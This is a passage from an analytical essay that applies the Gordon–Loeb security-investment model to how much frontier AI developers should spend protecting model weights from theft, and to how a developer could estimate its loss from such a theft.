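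Firms for which these extreme shares are optimal gain little by spending them. As *k* approaches 1, the curve becomes nearly a straight line, so each dollar removes nearly the same number of percentage points of risk until the risk is gone. If the first dollar saves slightly more than a dollar, so does almost every later one, and the firm spends nearly its whole expected loss to remove nearly all of it. At k = 1.01, its net gain is only about 4 percent of the expected loss. A developer in this position would lose little by spending nothing on security, at least if, as the model assumes, it cares only about average outcomes.

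### Spending that does little at first

Willemson credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, also from 2006, which depart further from Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. Hausken tried several shapes, including one on which returns to security first rise and then fall. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010), writes this logistic curve as

S(z, v) = v/(1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)),

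where γ (gamma) and φ (phi) are positive numbers. When γ is small, the first dollars achieve almost nothing. The effect then builds up quickly, and later dollars remove a roughly constant percentage of the remaining risk. A3 rules out this shape because returns do not diminish from the start.

If the example developer faces such a curve, with γ = 0.01 and φ chosen so that the rapid improvement centres on $1 billion of spending, the first $200 million now lowers the chance of theft only from 30 percent to 29.6 percent. The chance falls to about 15 percent at $1 billion and about 4 percent at $1.4 billion. The best amount to spend is $1.54 billion, or 51 percent of the expected loss, and spending it leaves a 2.4 percent chance of theft.

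The best budget under this curve can jump suddenly. If the developer's expected loss were a little below $1.62 billion, it should spend nothing, because no budget would pay for itself. If the expected loss were slightly higher, it should spend about $1.36 billion, or 84 percent of the expected loss. Krutilla and colleagues mention such jumps among the differences that Hausken found between curve shapes. If a developer's estimate of its expected loss could easily be wrong by half, reasonable people using the same curve could recommend either no new security or more than a billion dollars of it.

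In *Returns to information security investment*, Hausken (2014) returns to curves of this kind and allows them to be concave as well as convex. The usual convex curve implies that modest spending deters most attackers, whereas a concave curve implies that a firm must spend substantially before most of them give up. Hausken says the right shape depends on the attackers, the technology, law enforcement and the security environment. At the extreme, the curve becomes a step, where spending achieves nothing until it reaches a certain sum and then eliminates the risk.

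### Facilities that work only when complete

The step is a reasonable first approximation for an isolated computing facility, a data centre with purpose-built hardware and walls that keeps the weights cut off from outside networks. A developer that has finished half of the isolation still has a connection through which the weights can leave, so it gets most of the protection only when it closes the last such connection.

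Such a facility is an extreme case of the fixed cost that Gordon and Loeb's result rules out. Suppose the example developer had to pay $500 million before any spending reduced its risk, with each further $200 million halving the risk as before. It should still spend $676 million on top, for a total of $1.18 billion, or 39 percent of its expected loss. The investment would remain worthwhile up to a fixed cost of about $2.04 billion, at which point the total would be $2.71 billion, or 90 percent of the expected loss. If the fixed cost were any higher, the developer should buy nothing.

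The bound can fail when security does not improve gradually with spending. Suppose that ordinary measures do not help the example developer, but a $2 billion facility would cut the chance of theft from 30 percent to 3 percent. The facility would lower the expected loss from $3 billion to $300 million. That saving of $2.7 billion exceeds the price by $700 million, so the facility is worth building even though it costs 67 percent of the expected loss, which is above the Gordon–Loeb limit.

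A finance director who enforced the 37 percent limit would approve at most $1.10 billion. That is not enough to complete the facility, so the sensible choice under the cap is to spend nothing and accept the full $3 billion of expected loss. The rule would cost the developer $700 million. The facility would be worth building at any price up to $2.7 billion, or 90 percent of the expected loss.

The case depends heavily on the claim that nothing cheaper works. If the developer still had its original curve, $676 million of ordinary security would bring the chance of theft down to 2.9 percent, about what the facility achieves. Adding the facility to cut the remaining risk by nine-tenths would then prevent about $260 million in expected losses but cost $2 billion. So anyone who argues for exceeding the limit because the facility is indivisible also has to show that smaller measures fail against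 the expected attackers. This is much more plausible for a leading intelligence agency than for a criminal gang, because an agency that can defeat any one ordinary measure can perhaps defeat several.

The curve for an actual facility is probably less abrupt than a pure step. A developer might benefit somewhat from controlling the remaining connections more strictly before it closes the last one, and it could isolate its most valuable model first. Both would make the step more gradual, but they wouldn't necessarily make the curve log-convex.

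There is little evidence about which shape is right even for ordinary firms. Willemson's 2010 paper discusses a study by Tanaka and Matsuura of email viruses in Japan, which found that Gordon and Loeb's exponential curves fitted better than their power-law curves. The study compared only those two families, and Willemson points out that another might have fitted better. He also doubts that the exponential family in its original form can describe any real threat, because it implies that no amount of spending can reduce the risk to information that is otherwise certain to be stolen. Krutilla and colleagues cite a later review by Farrow and Szanton, which concluded that the shape is an empirical question and that many candidates could put the best level of spending above 37 percent.

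### Security that lasts more than one period

A separate problem is that the 2002 model covers a single period, whereas a data centre bought this year will still protect weights next year.

Krutilla and colleagues rebuilt the model to allow for this. They treat security as a stock of assets, such as equipment, software and trained people, that loses a fraction δ (delta) of its value each year. The firm discounts the future at a rate *r* because it could have invested the money elsewhere. They assume that an attack is certain at every moment and that the annual expected loss stays the same forever. The firm should add to its stock until the last dollar added saves *r* + δ dollars a year, rather than the full dollar required under the one-period rule.

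The sum r + δ is the yearly cost of keeping a dollar's worth of security. The 2002 model corresponds to a cost of one dollar, as if all security became worthless after a single period. Krutilla and colleagues consider discount rates (r) from 3 to 20 percent and depreciation rates (δ) from 10 to 33 percent, which put the yearly cost between 13 and 53 cents. They call these ranges illustrative, since nobody has good data on how fast a whole security system wears out.

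When security is cheaper, the firm should hold more of it. The optimal stock can be worth up to 0.37/(r + δ) times the annual expected loss, which is 70 percent of that loss at the high end of the cost range and 284 percent at the low end. But its yearly cost still cannot exceed 37 percent of that loss. The limit holds for the power-law curves, and by Lelarge's argument for any log-convex curve, as long as the firm applies it to the yearly cost and not to the purchase price.

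For one power-law curve, Krutilla and colleagues find that the best one-period budget avoids 37 percent of the expected loss, while with lasting assets the best stock avoids between 59 and 84 percent. The 37 percent figure matches the Gordon–Loeb limit only by coincidence. They also doubt the value of searching for theoretical maximums, since these depend on extreme parameter values, and suggest that finding realistic values would be more useful.

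Suppose the example developer's security loses 25 percent of its value a year and the developer discounts the future at 10 percent, so each dollar of security costs 35 cents a year. Suppose also that the developer's $3 billion expected loss recurs annually. On the original curve, the best stock of security rises from $676 million to about $980 million, and the chance of theft falls to 1 percent instead of 2.9 percent. This stock costs about $340 million a year, or 11 percent of the annual expected loss.

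The same calculation puts the $2 billion facility well within the limit. At 35 percent of its price per year, it costs $700 million annually, or 23 percent of the annual expected loss. The earlier figure of 67 percent came from charging the whole building to a single year, which suggests that some apparent violations of the limit are accounting errors. Lelarge's theorem still does not apply, because the facility still reduces risk in a single step. A $7 billion facility would cost $2.45 billion a year, or 82 percent of the annual expected loss, and would still be worth building.

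### Several models and long construction times

Developers replace their leading models often, so a facility may protect several generations of weights over its life. The 2002 Gordon–Loeb model doesn't cover this case because it treats each information set separately. If the $2 billion facility protected three successive generations, each with an expected loss of $3 billion, the 37 percent limit would most naturally apply to the $9 billion total, and the facility would cost 22 percent of that. Dividing the building's cost among the generations would not make them separate investments, because the developer cannot build a third of a facility for the first and decide about the rest later.

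That $9 billion is probably too high, because it ignores discounting and assumes that the facility protects the third model as well as the first. Attackers may have found ways around it by then. If their methods improved so fast that the facility lost nearly all its value within a year, δ would be close to 1 and the one-period model would be about right.

A facility that takes years to build has the opposite problem. Suppose the developer pays the $2 billion today but cannot move any weights in for three years. A one-year budget would include the cost but no benefit, so the developer would reject the facility at any price. But if the facility then saved $2.7 billion in each of three years, those savings would be worth about $5.5 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate, which is more than the facility's cost.

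This answer requires the developer to estimate how much models it has not yet trained will be worth and who will want to steal them. The developer also needs interim security for the weights it holds now, and some of that security will be useless once the facility opens. Waiting would allow better estimates, but a theft in the meantime would be irreversible. Krutilla and colleagues leave this kind of uncertainty and irreversibility to future work, and suggest using real options theory, which puts a value on being able to delay or change a decision.

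### Repeated and clustered attempts

The 2002 model also allows at most one attempt per period, whereas a determined attacker may try many times. Suppose the example developer will face ten independent attempts to steal its weights this year, however well it defends them, and each has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. Since the first theft does nearly all the damage, the expected loss is about $9.7 billion.

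Each $200 million still halves the chance that any one attempt succeeds. But the first $200 million cuts the chance of losing the weights during the year by only 17 percent, because an attacker with ten tries at 15 percent each will probably still get in. The next three increments of $200 million cut the remaining chance by 33, 41 and 46 percent. The chance of loss over the whole year is therefore not log-convex in spending, even though the chance for a single attempt is.

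With security this effective, the developer's optimal spending is about $1.33 billion, or 14 percent of the expected loss, which is still well under the limit. If each halving cost $1 billion, optimal spending would be $4.16 billion, or 43 percent, which exceeds the limit. With a single attempt at that price, it would be 35 percent.

Clustering changes the calculation again. Suppose attempts still average ten a year but come in bursts, so that each year has an even chance of twenty or none. Before any new spending, the chance of losing the weights falls from 97 percent to about 50 percent, because any theft after the first in a burst only takes the same file. A burst also lets the developer tighten security after the first failed attempt, instead of setting the whole budget at the start of the year. This works only if the developer notices the attempt and can put the necessary measures in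 place in days rather than years.

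## Estimating how spending changes the chance of theft

The calculations so far assumed a curve for the example developer. A real developer would have to estimate the threat probability *t*, the vulnerability *v* and the breach-probability function S(z, v) for its own weights, mostly from expert opinion and incidents at other organisations.

### What the inputs mean for weights

The threat probability *t* depends on what counts as an attempt. Automated programs probe every large company's network all day, so a developer that counts each probe should set *t* at 1 and *v* very low. If it counts only planned campaigns to steal the weights, *t* is lower and *v* much higher. Either definition works if the developer uses the same one for both numbers. If a theft would cost $10 billion, a *t* of 0.5 and a *v* of 0.6 give an expected loss of $3 billion, the same as the example developer's *t* of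 1 and *v* of 0.3.

A developer can get some idea of *t* for criminals from its own logs and from other technology companies, but it has much less evidence for states. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which suggests how many a leading power can run, but not how many would target AI developers. Governments know more about this than companies do. That may be one reason why the industry, government and civil society leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second among priorities for AI security.

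A developer can measure its vulnerability more directly by paying people to attack it. RAND's benchmarks call for outside reviews at SL2, an elite external team at SL3 and repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. But a small probability is hard to estimate from a few tests. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 14 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 3 percent would take about 100 failed attacks in a row.

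Testers also have to be as skilled as the attackers they imitate. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. At that rate, 100 tests would take 25 years. Any successful test would also lead to repairs, after which the earlier results would no longer describe the current system.

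The curve S(z, v) is even harder to estimate. Estimating it requires knowing the chance of theft at several levels of spending with everything else held constant, but a developer observes outcomes only at the level it chose.

### RAND's ratings of 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 report contains the most systematic expert judgement about weight theft. It lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It rates how feasible each one is for each of the five attacker tiers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

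Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND showed them tentative ratings, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. The published ratings are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and RAND set aside opinions that documented cases contradicted.

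Each rating roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation by the most capable member of a tier could carry out the attack. Despite the similarity, a developer can't use these ratings as values of *v*, because RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, a much weaker target than today's frontier developers. The scale also isn't tied to percentages, so a 4 doesn't necessarily mean twice the likelihood of a 2.

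An attack also counts as successful if it helps the attacker get closer to the weights without reaching them. Estimating the chance of theft therefore requires knowing how the attacks combine. If a theft requires three steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the theft has a 51 percent chance of succeeding. If there are instead three independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of reaching the weights, the chance that at least one works is 49 percent. So attacks with very different ratings can produce nearly the same chance of theft.

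The ratings also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. In the Gordon–Loeb model, that willingness is part of *t*, so multiplying a rating by a separate estimate of *t* would count it twice.

The ratings are more useful for comparing tiers. RAND found eight vectors that are probably infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for at least one of the two state tiers. A developer that worries only about criminals can ignore these eight, but one that worries about states must consider them, and it will have learned nothing about them from its experience with criminals. This is a good reason to estimate a separate curve for each kind of attacker.

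The experts also agreed much more about the lower tiers than about states. Their views on stopping states ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In the model, a state's chance of stealing the weights would fall quickly with spending under the first view and stay flat under the second.

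### The price of a security level

To use existing security levels as points on the curve, a developer would need to know the chance of theft at each level and the cost of reaching it.

RAND says only that SL3 would "likely" stop an attempted theft. If that means 60 to 90 percent of the time, an attempt has a 10 to 40 percent chance of success. If a successful theft would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per attempt is $1 billion to $4 billion. The levels are also not independent evidence, because RAND used the feasibility ratings to help decide which measures belonged in each level.

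There is more information about how long each security level would take to reach than about how much it would cost. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, while SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from the national security community. The table combines these estimates with the number of independent security layers in RAND's benchmarks and the one published price, from Nevo.

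| Level | Independent security layers | Estimated time | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | About 1 year | No known figure |
| SL4 | 4 | 2 to 3 years | No known figure |
| SL5 | 8 | At least 5 years | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities |

These times are guesses from a small group of experts. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, is also a senior author of the 2026 paper. Several of his co-authors on that paper work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the paper's recommendations could expand the company's market.

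The SL5 Task Force, a separate group, is working to a faster schedule. In its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group aims for 2028 or 2029 and wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Five years from the July 2026 estimate would be mid-2031. The task force's dates are a goal and the 2031 date is a forecast, so they are not strictly comparable, but a developer that planned around 2028 could easily be wrong by several years.

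Gekker and colleagues say that each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last. This slightly supports the 37 percent limit, because if each layer has the same effect but costs more, the curve relating the chance of theft to spending is log-convex, provided that the layers fail independently and the developer can buy them in reasonably small increments.

Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars covers whole data centres, and a developer would need most of the same chips, buildings and power without SL5. Only the *extra* cost of making them secure counts towards *z*. If building to SL5 added 15 percent (an invented figure) to the cost of a $30 billion data centre, *z* would be $4.5 billion. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the actual premium. For scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to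 the public, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Some of the cost would not appear in a security budget. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires each set of protected weights to stay in a single facility and large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. If stricter access reduced a firm's $20 billion annual revenue by a tenth, security would cost it $2 billion a year on top of its spending on guards and hardware. According to RAND, the SL4 and SL5 measures that seemed likely to reduce productivity were the most controversial among its experts, who disagreed widely about the costs and benefits of these measures.

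### What developers spend now

No leading developer appears to publish what it spends on protecting its weights. The closest available figure is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which estimated that meeting the company's ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

As a rough illustration, a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees who cost $600,000 each per year would have 250 to 500 of them working on security, at a cost of $150 million to $300 million a year. This figure excludes equipment and buildings but includes people who protect customer data and office networks as well as weights. Because it is a total, even an exact headcount would not show how much an additional dollar reduces the chance of theft.

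A detailed breakdown of security spending could help an attacker, so developers have a reason to keep it private. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some material that staff and the board can see, partly to avoid revealing too much to attackers about the company's current protections.

Policy research has not yet filled the gap. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways of getting developers to adopt stronger security, and expect government-enforced standards to impose the largest costs. But they rank the burden on industry from low to high without estimating it in money.

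### Measuring the curve at ordinary organisations

Ordinary companies should be easier to study, since there are many more of them and criminals attack them constantly. *SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool that helps companies apply the Gordon–Loeb model, gives the example of an online shop that suffers about three successful phishing attacks a year, each costing $30,000. A $25,000 product that stops half of them would save $45,000. The paper concludes that the product isn't worth buying because its return of 0.8 is below 1, but the formula already subtracts the price, so any return above zero is a gain. The shop can calculate this because it has a history of incidents, which a developer lacks for its weights.

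Even for ordinary organisations, researchers have learned more about how they spend on security than about what the spending achieves. Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh (2005) found that Japanese local governments' security investment depended on how vulnerable they were. This tests whether organisations behave roughly as the model predicts, but it does not show how much risk an extra yen removed.

Researchers could estimate how spending changes the chance of theft by comparing organisations that spend a lot on security with those that spend little. A serious problem with such comparisons, which Woods and Böhme pointed out in their 2021 review of research on quantifying cyber risk, is that organisations differ in how exposed they are to attack. Suppose a little-known firm spends $10 million and faces one serious attempt a year, with a 10 percent chance of success. A famous firm spends $100 million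 and faces 20 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The famous firm's annual chance of a breach is 33 percent, more than three times the little-known firm's, even though each attempt is only a fifth as likely to succeed. A researcher who saw only spending and breaches might wrongly conclude that spending more on security makes a breach more likely.

Undetected thefts distort the comparison in the same direction, because better security also detects a larger share of thefts. If a firm has a 10 percent chance of theft and notices a fifth of thefts, it has about a 2 percent chance of recording one. A firm that halves its risk but notices four-fifths of thefts has a 4 percent chance of recording one. This distortion matters even more for weights, because their theft is easy to miss.

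*Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (Chong, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adds that there is too little detailed data on how security investment changes the frequency and size of losses. It instead models the structure of a firm's systems, linking each threat to the weaknesses it exploits and the assets those weaknesses expose. The firm can then work out which paths a new protection would close and what losses that would prevent. This seems the most promising approach for model weights, since RAND has already catalogued the attack vectors and the measures against them. However, the paper demonstrates its method on a dataset of past cyber incidents, whereas a developer would have to estimate most of the probabilities by judgement.

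In practice, people often guess. Franco and colleagues describe the model as difficult to calibrate, and the curve they present comes from earlier work in which two managers of a hypothetical company estimated it together. On that curve, spending one-thousandth of the potential loss halves the chance of a breach. For the example developer, the first $10 million would halve the risk, instead of the first $200 million. The best amount to spend would fall from $676 million to about $163 million, and the remaining chance of theft would be 1.7 percent instead of 2.9 percent. The developer could not determine from public evidence which of these curves is closer to the truth.

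### Separate curves for criminals and states

The example developer's single curve treats all attackers alike. RAND's ratings suggest that this is wrong, so suppose instead that the 30 percent vulnerability has two parts. Criminals have a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights, and each $50 million of spending halves it. A state has a 10 percent chance, and halving that takes $1 billion. As before, all the figures are invented. (Adding the two chances slightly overcounts cases where both would succeed. If they were independent, the total would be 28 percent.)

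With spending *z* in millions of dollars, the chance of theft is now

S(z) = 0.2 × 2^(−z/50) + 0.1 × 2^(−z/1000).

The developer should again stop when another dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens at about $299 million.

| Additional spending | Chance of theft by criminals | Chance of theft by a state | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 10% | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
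| $100 million | 5% | 9.3% | $1,433 million | $1,533 million |
| $200 million | 1.3% | 8.7% | $996 million | $1,196 million |
| $299 million (best) | 0.3% | 8.1% | $844 million | $1,143 million |
| $676 million (best on the single curve) | Almost 0% | 6.3% | $626 million | $1,302 million |
| $1,000 million | Almost 0% | 5% | $500 million | $1,500 million |

The best budget removes about 98 percent of the criminal risk but leaves about 81 percent of the state risk. It is less than half the budget calculated from the single curve, even though the chance of theft is much higher, at 8.4 percent instead of 2.9 percent. If the state were the only threat, the first dollar would save only 69 cents, so the developer would spend nothing. It spends against the state only because the same measures also stop criminals. Without the state threat, the best budget would be $240 million.

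The $299 million is 10 percent of the expected loss, well below the 37 percent limit. This is no accident of the numbers, because the sum of two log-convex functions is always log-convex. For a smooth positive function *f*, log-convexity means that f·f″ ≥ (f′)², where f′ is the slope and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If *g* also satisfies this condition, then

f·g″ + g·f″ ≥ 2√(f·f″·g·g″) ≥ 2|f′·g′|.

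The first step holds because the average of two non-negative numbers is never less than the square root of their product. Adding the separate conditions for *f* and *g* gives

(f + g)(f″ + g″) ≥ (f′ + g′)²,

which is the same condition for the sum. In the example, the first $1 million removes about 0.95 percent of the total risk. By $299 million, most of what remains is the state's share, and another $1 million removes only 0.12 percent. Mixing attacker tiers therefore does not break the limit by itself. It could still fail if one of the tiers has a curve that is not log-convex, such as a state that only a complete isolated facility can stop.

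A bigger danger is that a developer will measure how well its spending works against criminals and assume it works as well against states. The first $50 million reduces the total chance of theft from 30 percent to 19.7 percent. If the developer assumed that every later $50 million would remove the same share of the remaining risk, it would spend about $380 million and believe it had cut the chance to 1.2 percent. The actual chance would be 7.8 percent, nearly all of it from the state.

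The disagreement among RAND's experts has a similar effect. If $50 million halved the state's chance of stealing the weights, as it does for criminals, the best budget would be about $269 million, leaving a 0.7 percent chance of theft. If no amount of spending could reduce the state's chance, the best budget would be $240 million, leaving a 10.7 percent chance of theft. Whatever it costs to halve the state's chance, the best budget stays between $240 million and about $410 million. So the developer can estimate reasonably well how much to spend even if it has little idea how safe that will make it, at least while it is choosing among ordinary measures that it can buy gradually.

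If an SL5 facility removed nine-tenths of the risk of theft by states that remains after $299 million of ordinary security, it would save about $730 million in expected losses over one year, far less than its invented $4.5 billion premium. With the rest of its security unchanged, the developer would need to put the damage from a theft at more than $61 billion, instead of $10 billion, for the facility to pay for itself in a single year.

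### How long an estimate lasts

Any curve a developer estimated would also go out of date. RAND's ratings describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. A year later, Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system. Few people had expected AI to do this so soon.

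By 2026 AI developers were advising other companies to revise their defences. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* ranks its advice by which protections the company has seen remain effective and which have weakened. Its first recommendation is to install software fixes faster, because AI models are very good at recognising flaws that already have a fix. A company that takes a month to install fixes may therefore be less secure than it was a year earlier, even if its defences haven't changed.

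AI also helps defenders, for example by checking code for flaws before attackers find them. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its rollout. That seems plausible for a large company with many old systems, but it is less obvious for a frontier developer, which may have the best models before anyone else.

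Suppose the example developer has already spent its $299 million when better attack tools double the price of each halving of the criminal risk, from $50 million to $100 million, for both past and new spending. The chance of theft by criminals would rise from 0.3 percent to 2.5 percent, and the best total budget would rise to about $479 million. If AI helped the defence instead and cut the price to $25 million, the best total budget would fall to about $179 million.

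AI may also narrow the gap between the tiers, since Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. The definition of SL3 would not change, because it refers to the attackers a system can stop, but the measures that qualify a developer for SL3 today might no longer be enough. In the extreme case, criminals become as hard to stop as the state, and it takes $1 billion to halve either risk. The example developer's best budget then rises from $299 million to $1.06 billion, or 35 percent of its expected loss, close to the Gordon–Loeb limit. Even after spending that much, it would have a 14 percent chance of losing its weights.

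Every few months, a developer can re-estimate how spending changes the chance of theft and adjust its monitoring or staffing to match. It has much less freedom to change its buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that companies cannot add the slowest parts of SL5 at short notice. To plan these features, the developer has to guess what attackers will be able to do around 2030, even though it can barely estimate how spending affects the chance of theft in 2026.

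## Estimating what a theft would cost the developer

Every budget calculated so far depends on an invented potential loss as well as an invented curve. The example developer's $10 billion loss is just a convenient round number. A real developer would have to estimate its own loss, and the numbers that are easiest to find don't measure it.

The Gordon–Loeb model calls for the private loss, which is the fall in the developer's own future profits:

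private loss = value today of expected profits without the theft − value today of expected profits after it.

Harm to other people counts toward the developer's private loss only where courts or regulators make the developer pay for it. An unprofitable developer can still incur a private loss from a theft. If it expected to lose $2 billion next year and a theft raises that loss to $3 billion, its private loss from the theft is $1 billion.

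### Training cost, retraining cost and market value

The most common substitute is the cost of training the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, keeps a database of such estimates. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts them up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Epoch AI converts the number of calculations in a training run into dollars with the formula

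cost = calculations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second and 40 percent utilisation, would need about 351 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $702 million.

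The cost of the final training run leaves out most of what the developer spent. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model.

But even a complete figure for training cost would not measure the loss from a theft, because the developer has already spent that money and still has the weights. A model that cost $700 million to train might be earning $30 billion a year when someone copies it, or it might be a week from retirement. The loss would differ between these cases even though the training cost is the same.

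A developer whose weights are copied still has the originals, so it doesn't need to retrain the model unless it suspects that the intruder also tampered with them. Retraining costs would also matter if the thief destroyed the only copy, but backups prevent that. The developer might speed up work on its next model to regain its lead. Only the extra cost of speeding up would then count as a loss from the theft, and the developer should pay it only to avoid a larger loss of profit.

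Market value, by contrast, overstates the loss. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic could go public at more than $1 trillion. That valuation would cover the company's staff, contracts, cash (which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion) and every model it will ever sell, while a thief copies only one of those models.

The *drop* in market value after a theft would be a much better measure, since it reflects what investors think the company has lost in future profits. A 1 percent drop for a company worth $1 trillion would be $10 billion, the example developer's whole loss. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell about 4 percent on news of one quarter of slower growth. But share prices react only to thefts that investors hear about, and no developer has yet confirmed one, so the loss has to be estimated by adding up its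 parts.

### Customers who leave and customers who pay less

Some customers may leave for the thief or for a company the thief supplies. The lost profit is the revenue those customers would have brought in, multiplied by the share the developer would have kept.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. That margin understates the profit lost when a customer leaves, because it is calculated after subtracting research and training costs, which continue without the customer. The developer saves mainly the cost of the computing power that the customer would have used. If that cost is half of the customer's revenue, each dollar of lost sales reduces profit by 50 cents.

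The saving could be smaller if the developer has signed long contracts for computing power, as Anthropic has, because it may have to keep paying for chips that nobody is using. But a developer that is short of chips can give the freed capacity to another customer and lose very little.

Customers who stay may also demand lower prices once a copy is on sale. A price cut doesn't reduce the developer's computing expenses, so it comes entirely out of profit. For a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, cutting all prices by 5 percent would cost $3 billion a year. Losing 5 percent of its customers would cost only $1.5 billion if it keeps half of each dollar of sales.

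The number of customers who leave depends largely on how many the thief can serve. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. A Chinese company with a perfect copy of an American model would still struggle to run it for the American company's customers.

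Revenue figures suggest a rough upper limit on the loss. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If a developer earned half of that combined total, the six firms together would earn about a fifth as much as it does. To take a fifth of the developer's sales, they would have to double their revenue, with all the growth coming from sales it would otherwise have made.

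A public leak could do more damage than this, since any cloud company with spare chips could then run the model. Large companies in America and Europe would probably hesitate to use weights they knew were stolen, but they could still mention the leaked model when negotiating prices.

### A shorter lead

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If a rival would have matched the stolen model in seven months anyway, the theft makes that competition start earlier, and the developer loses some sales for only those seven months.

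The effect on later models is harder to judge. The thief's engineers can study how the developer built the model and train their own next model from a better starting point, so the developer's next model may also have a shorter lead. The developer's loss depends on how much profit it was making from its lead. Axios warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. A developer whose American competitors already sell something comparable makes little extra profit from being ahead of China, so a theft would cost it less.

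### Regulators, courts and trust

In the S-1 it filed for its share sale in October 2026, Anthropic describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). The company also warns that a real or perceived failure to keep foreign state actors from accessing or misusing its technology could lead to regulatory action, reputational harm and lost business. Lawyers write such risk factors to cover what might happen, so they are better evidence that a cost exists than of its size.

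An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of the size of the loss. The US Commerce Department imposed global export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the department lifted the restrictions, Zhou reports. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected more such standoffs. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is about $183 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales for two weeks would cost it $2.6 billion.

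Restricting sales of a model makes less sense once a thief has it. A government might still order a halt to sales while investigators find out how the thief got in, especially if the developer has newer models on the same network.

A theft damages customers' trust only if they learn of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts. A theft might have a similar effect on a bank or hospital that sends the developer confidential documents. The stolen file would not contain those documents, but the customer could reasonably wonder how well the developer guards them. The estimate should count a customer who leaves for this reason only once, and not again among those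 who leave for the thief's cheaper copy.

### What rivals can get without stealing

The private loss is how much worse off the developer is after a theft than it would have been without one. Rivals would still catch up if there were no theft, so anything that helps them do so without the weights, legally or not, reduces the loss a theft causes.

The simplest way for a developer to reduce its loss from a theft is to replace the stolen model quickly. If it releases a better model three months after the theft instead of twelve, the stolen one competes for a quarter of the time. Rivals seem to care a lot about having the newest version. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, redirected its copying effort to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

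Customers who mainly want a low price can also use open-weights models, which cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A stolen model would therefore mostly attract customers who need something the free models cannot yet do.

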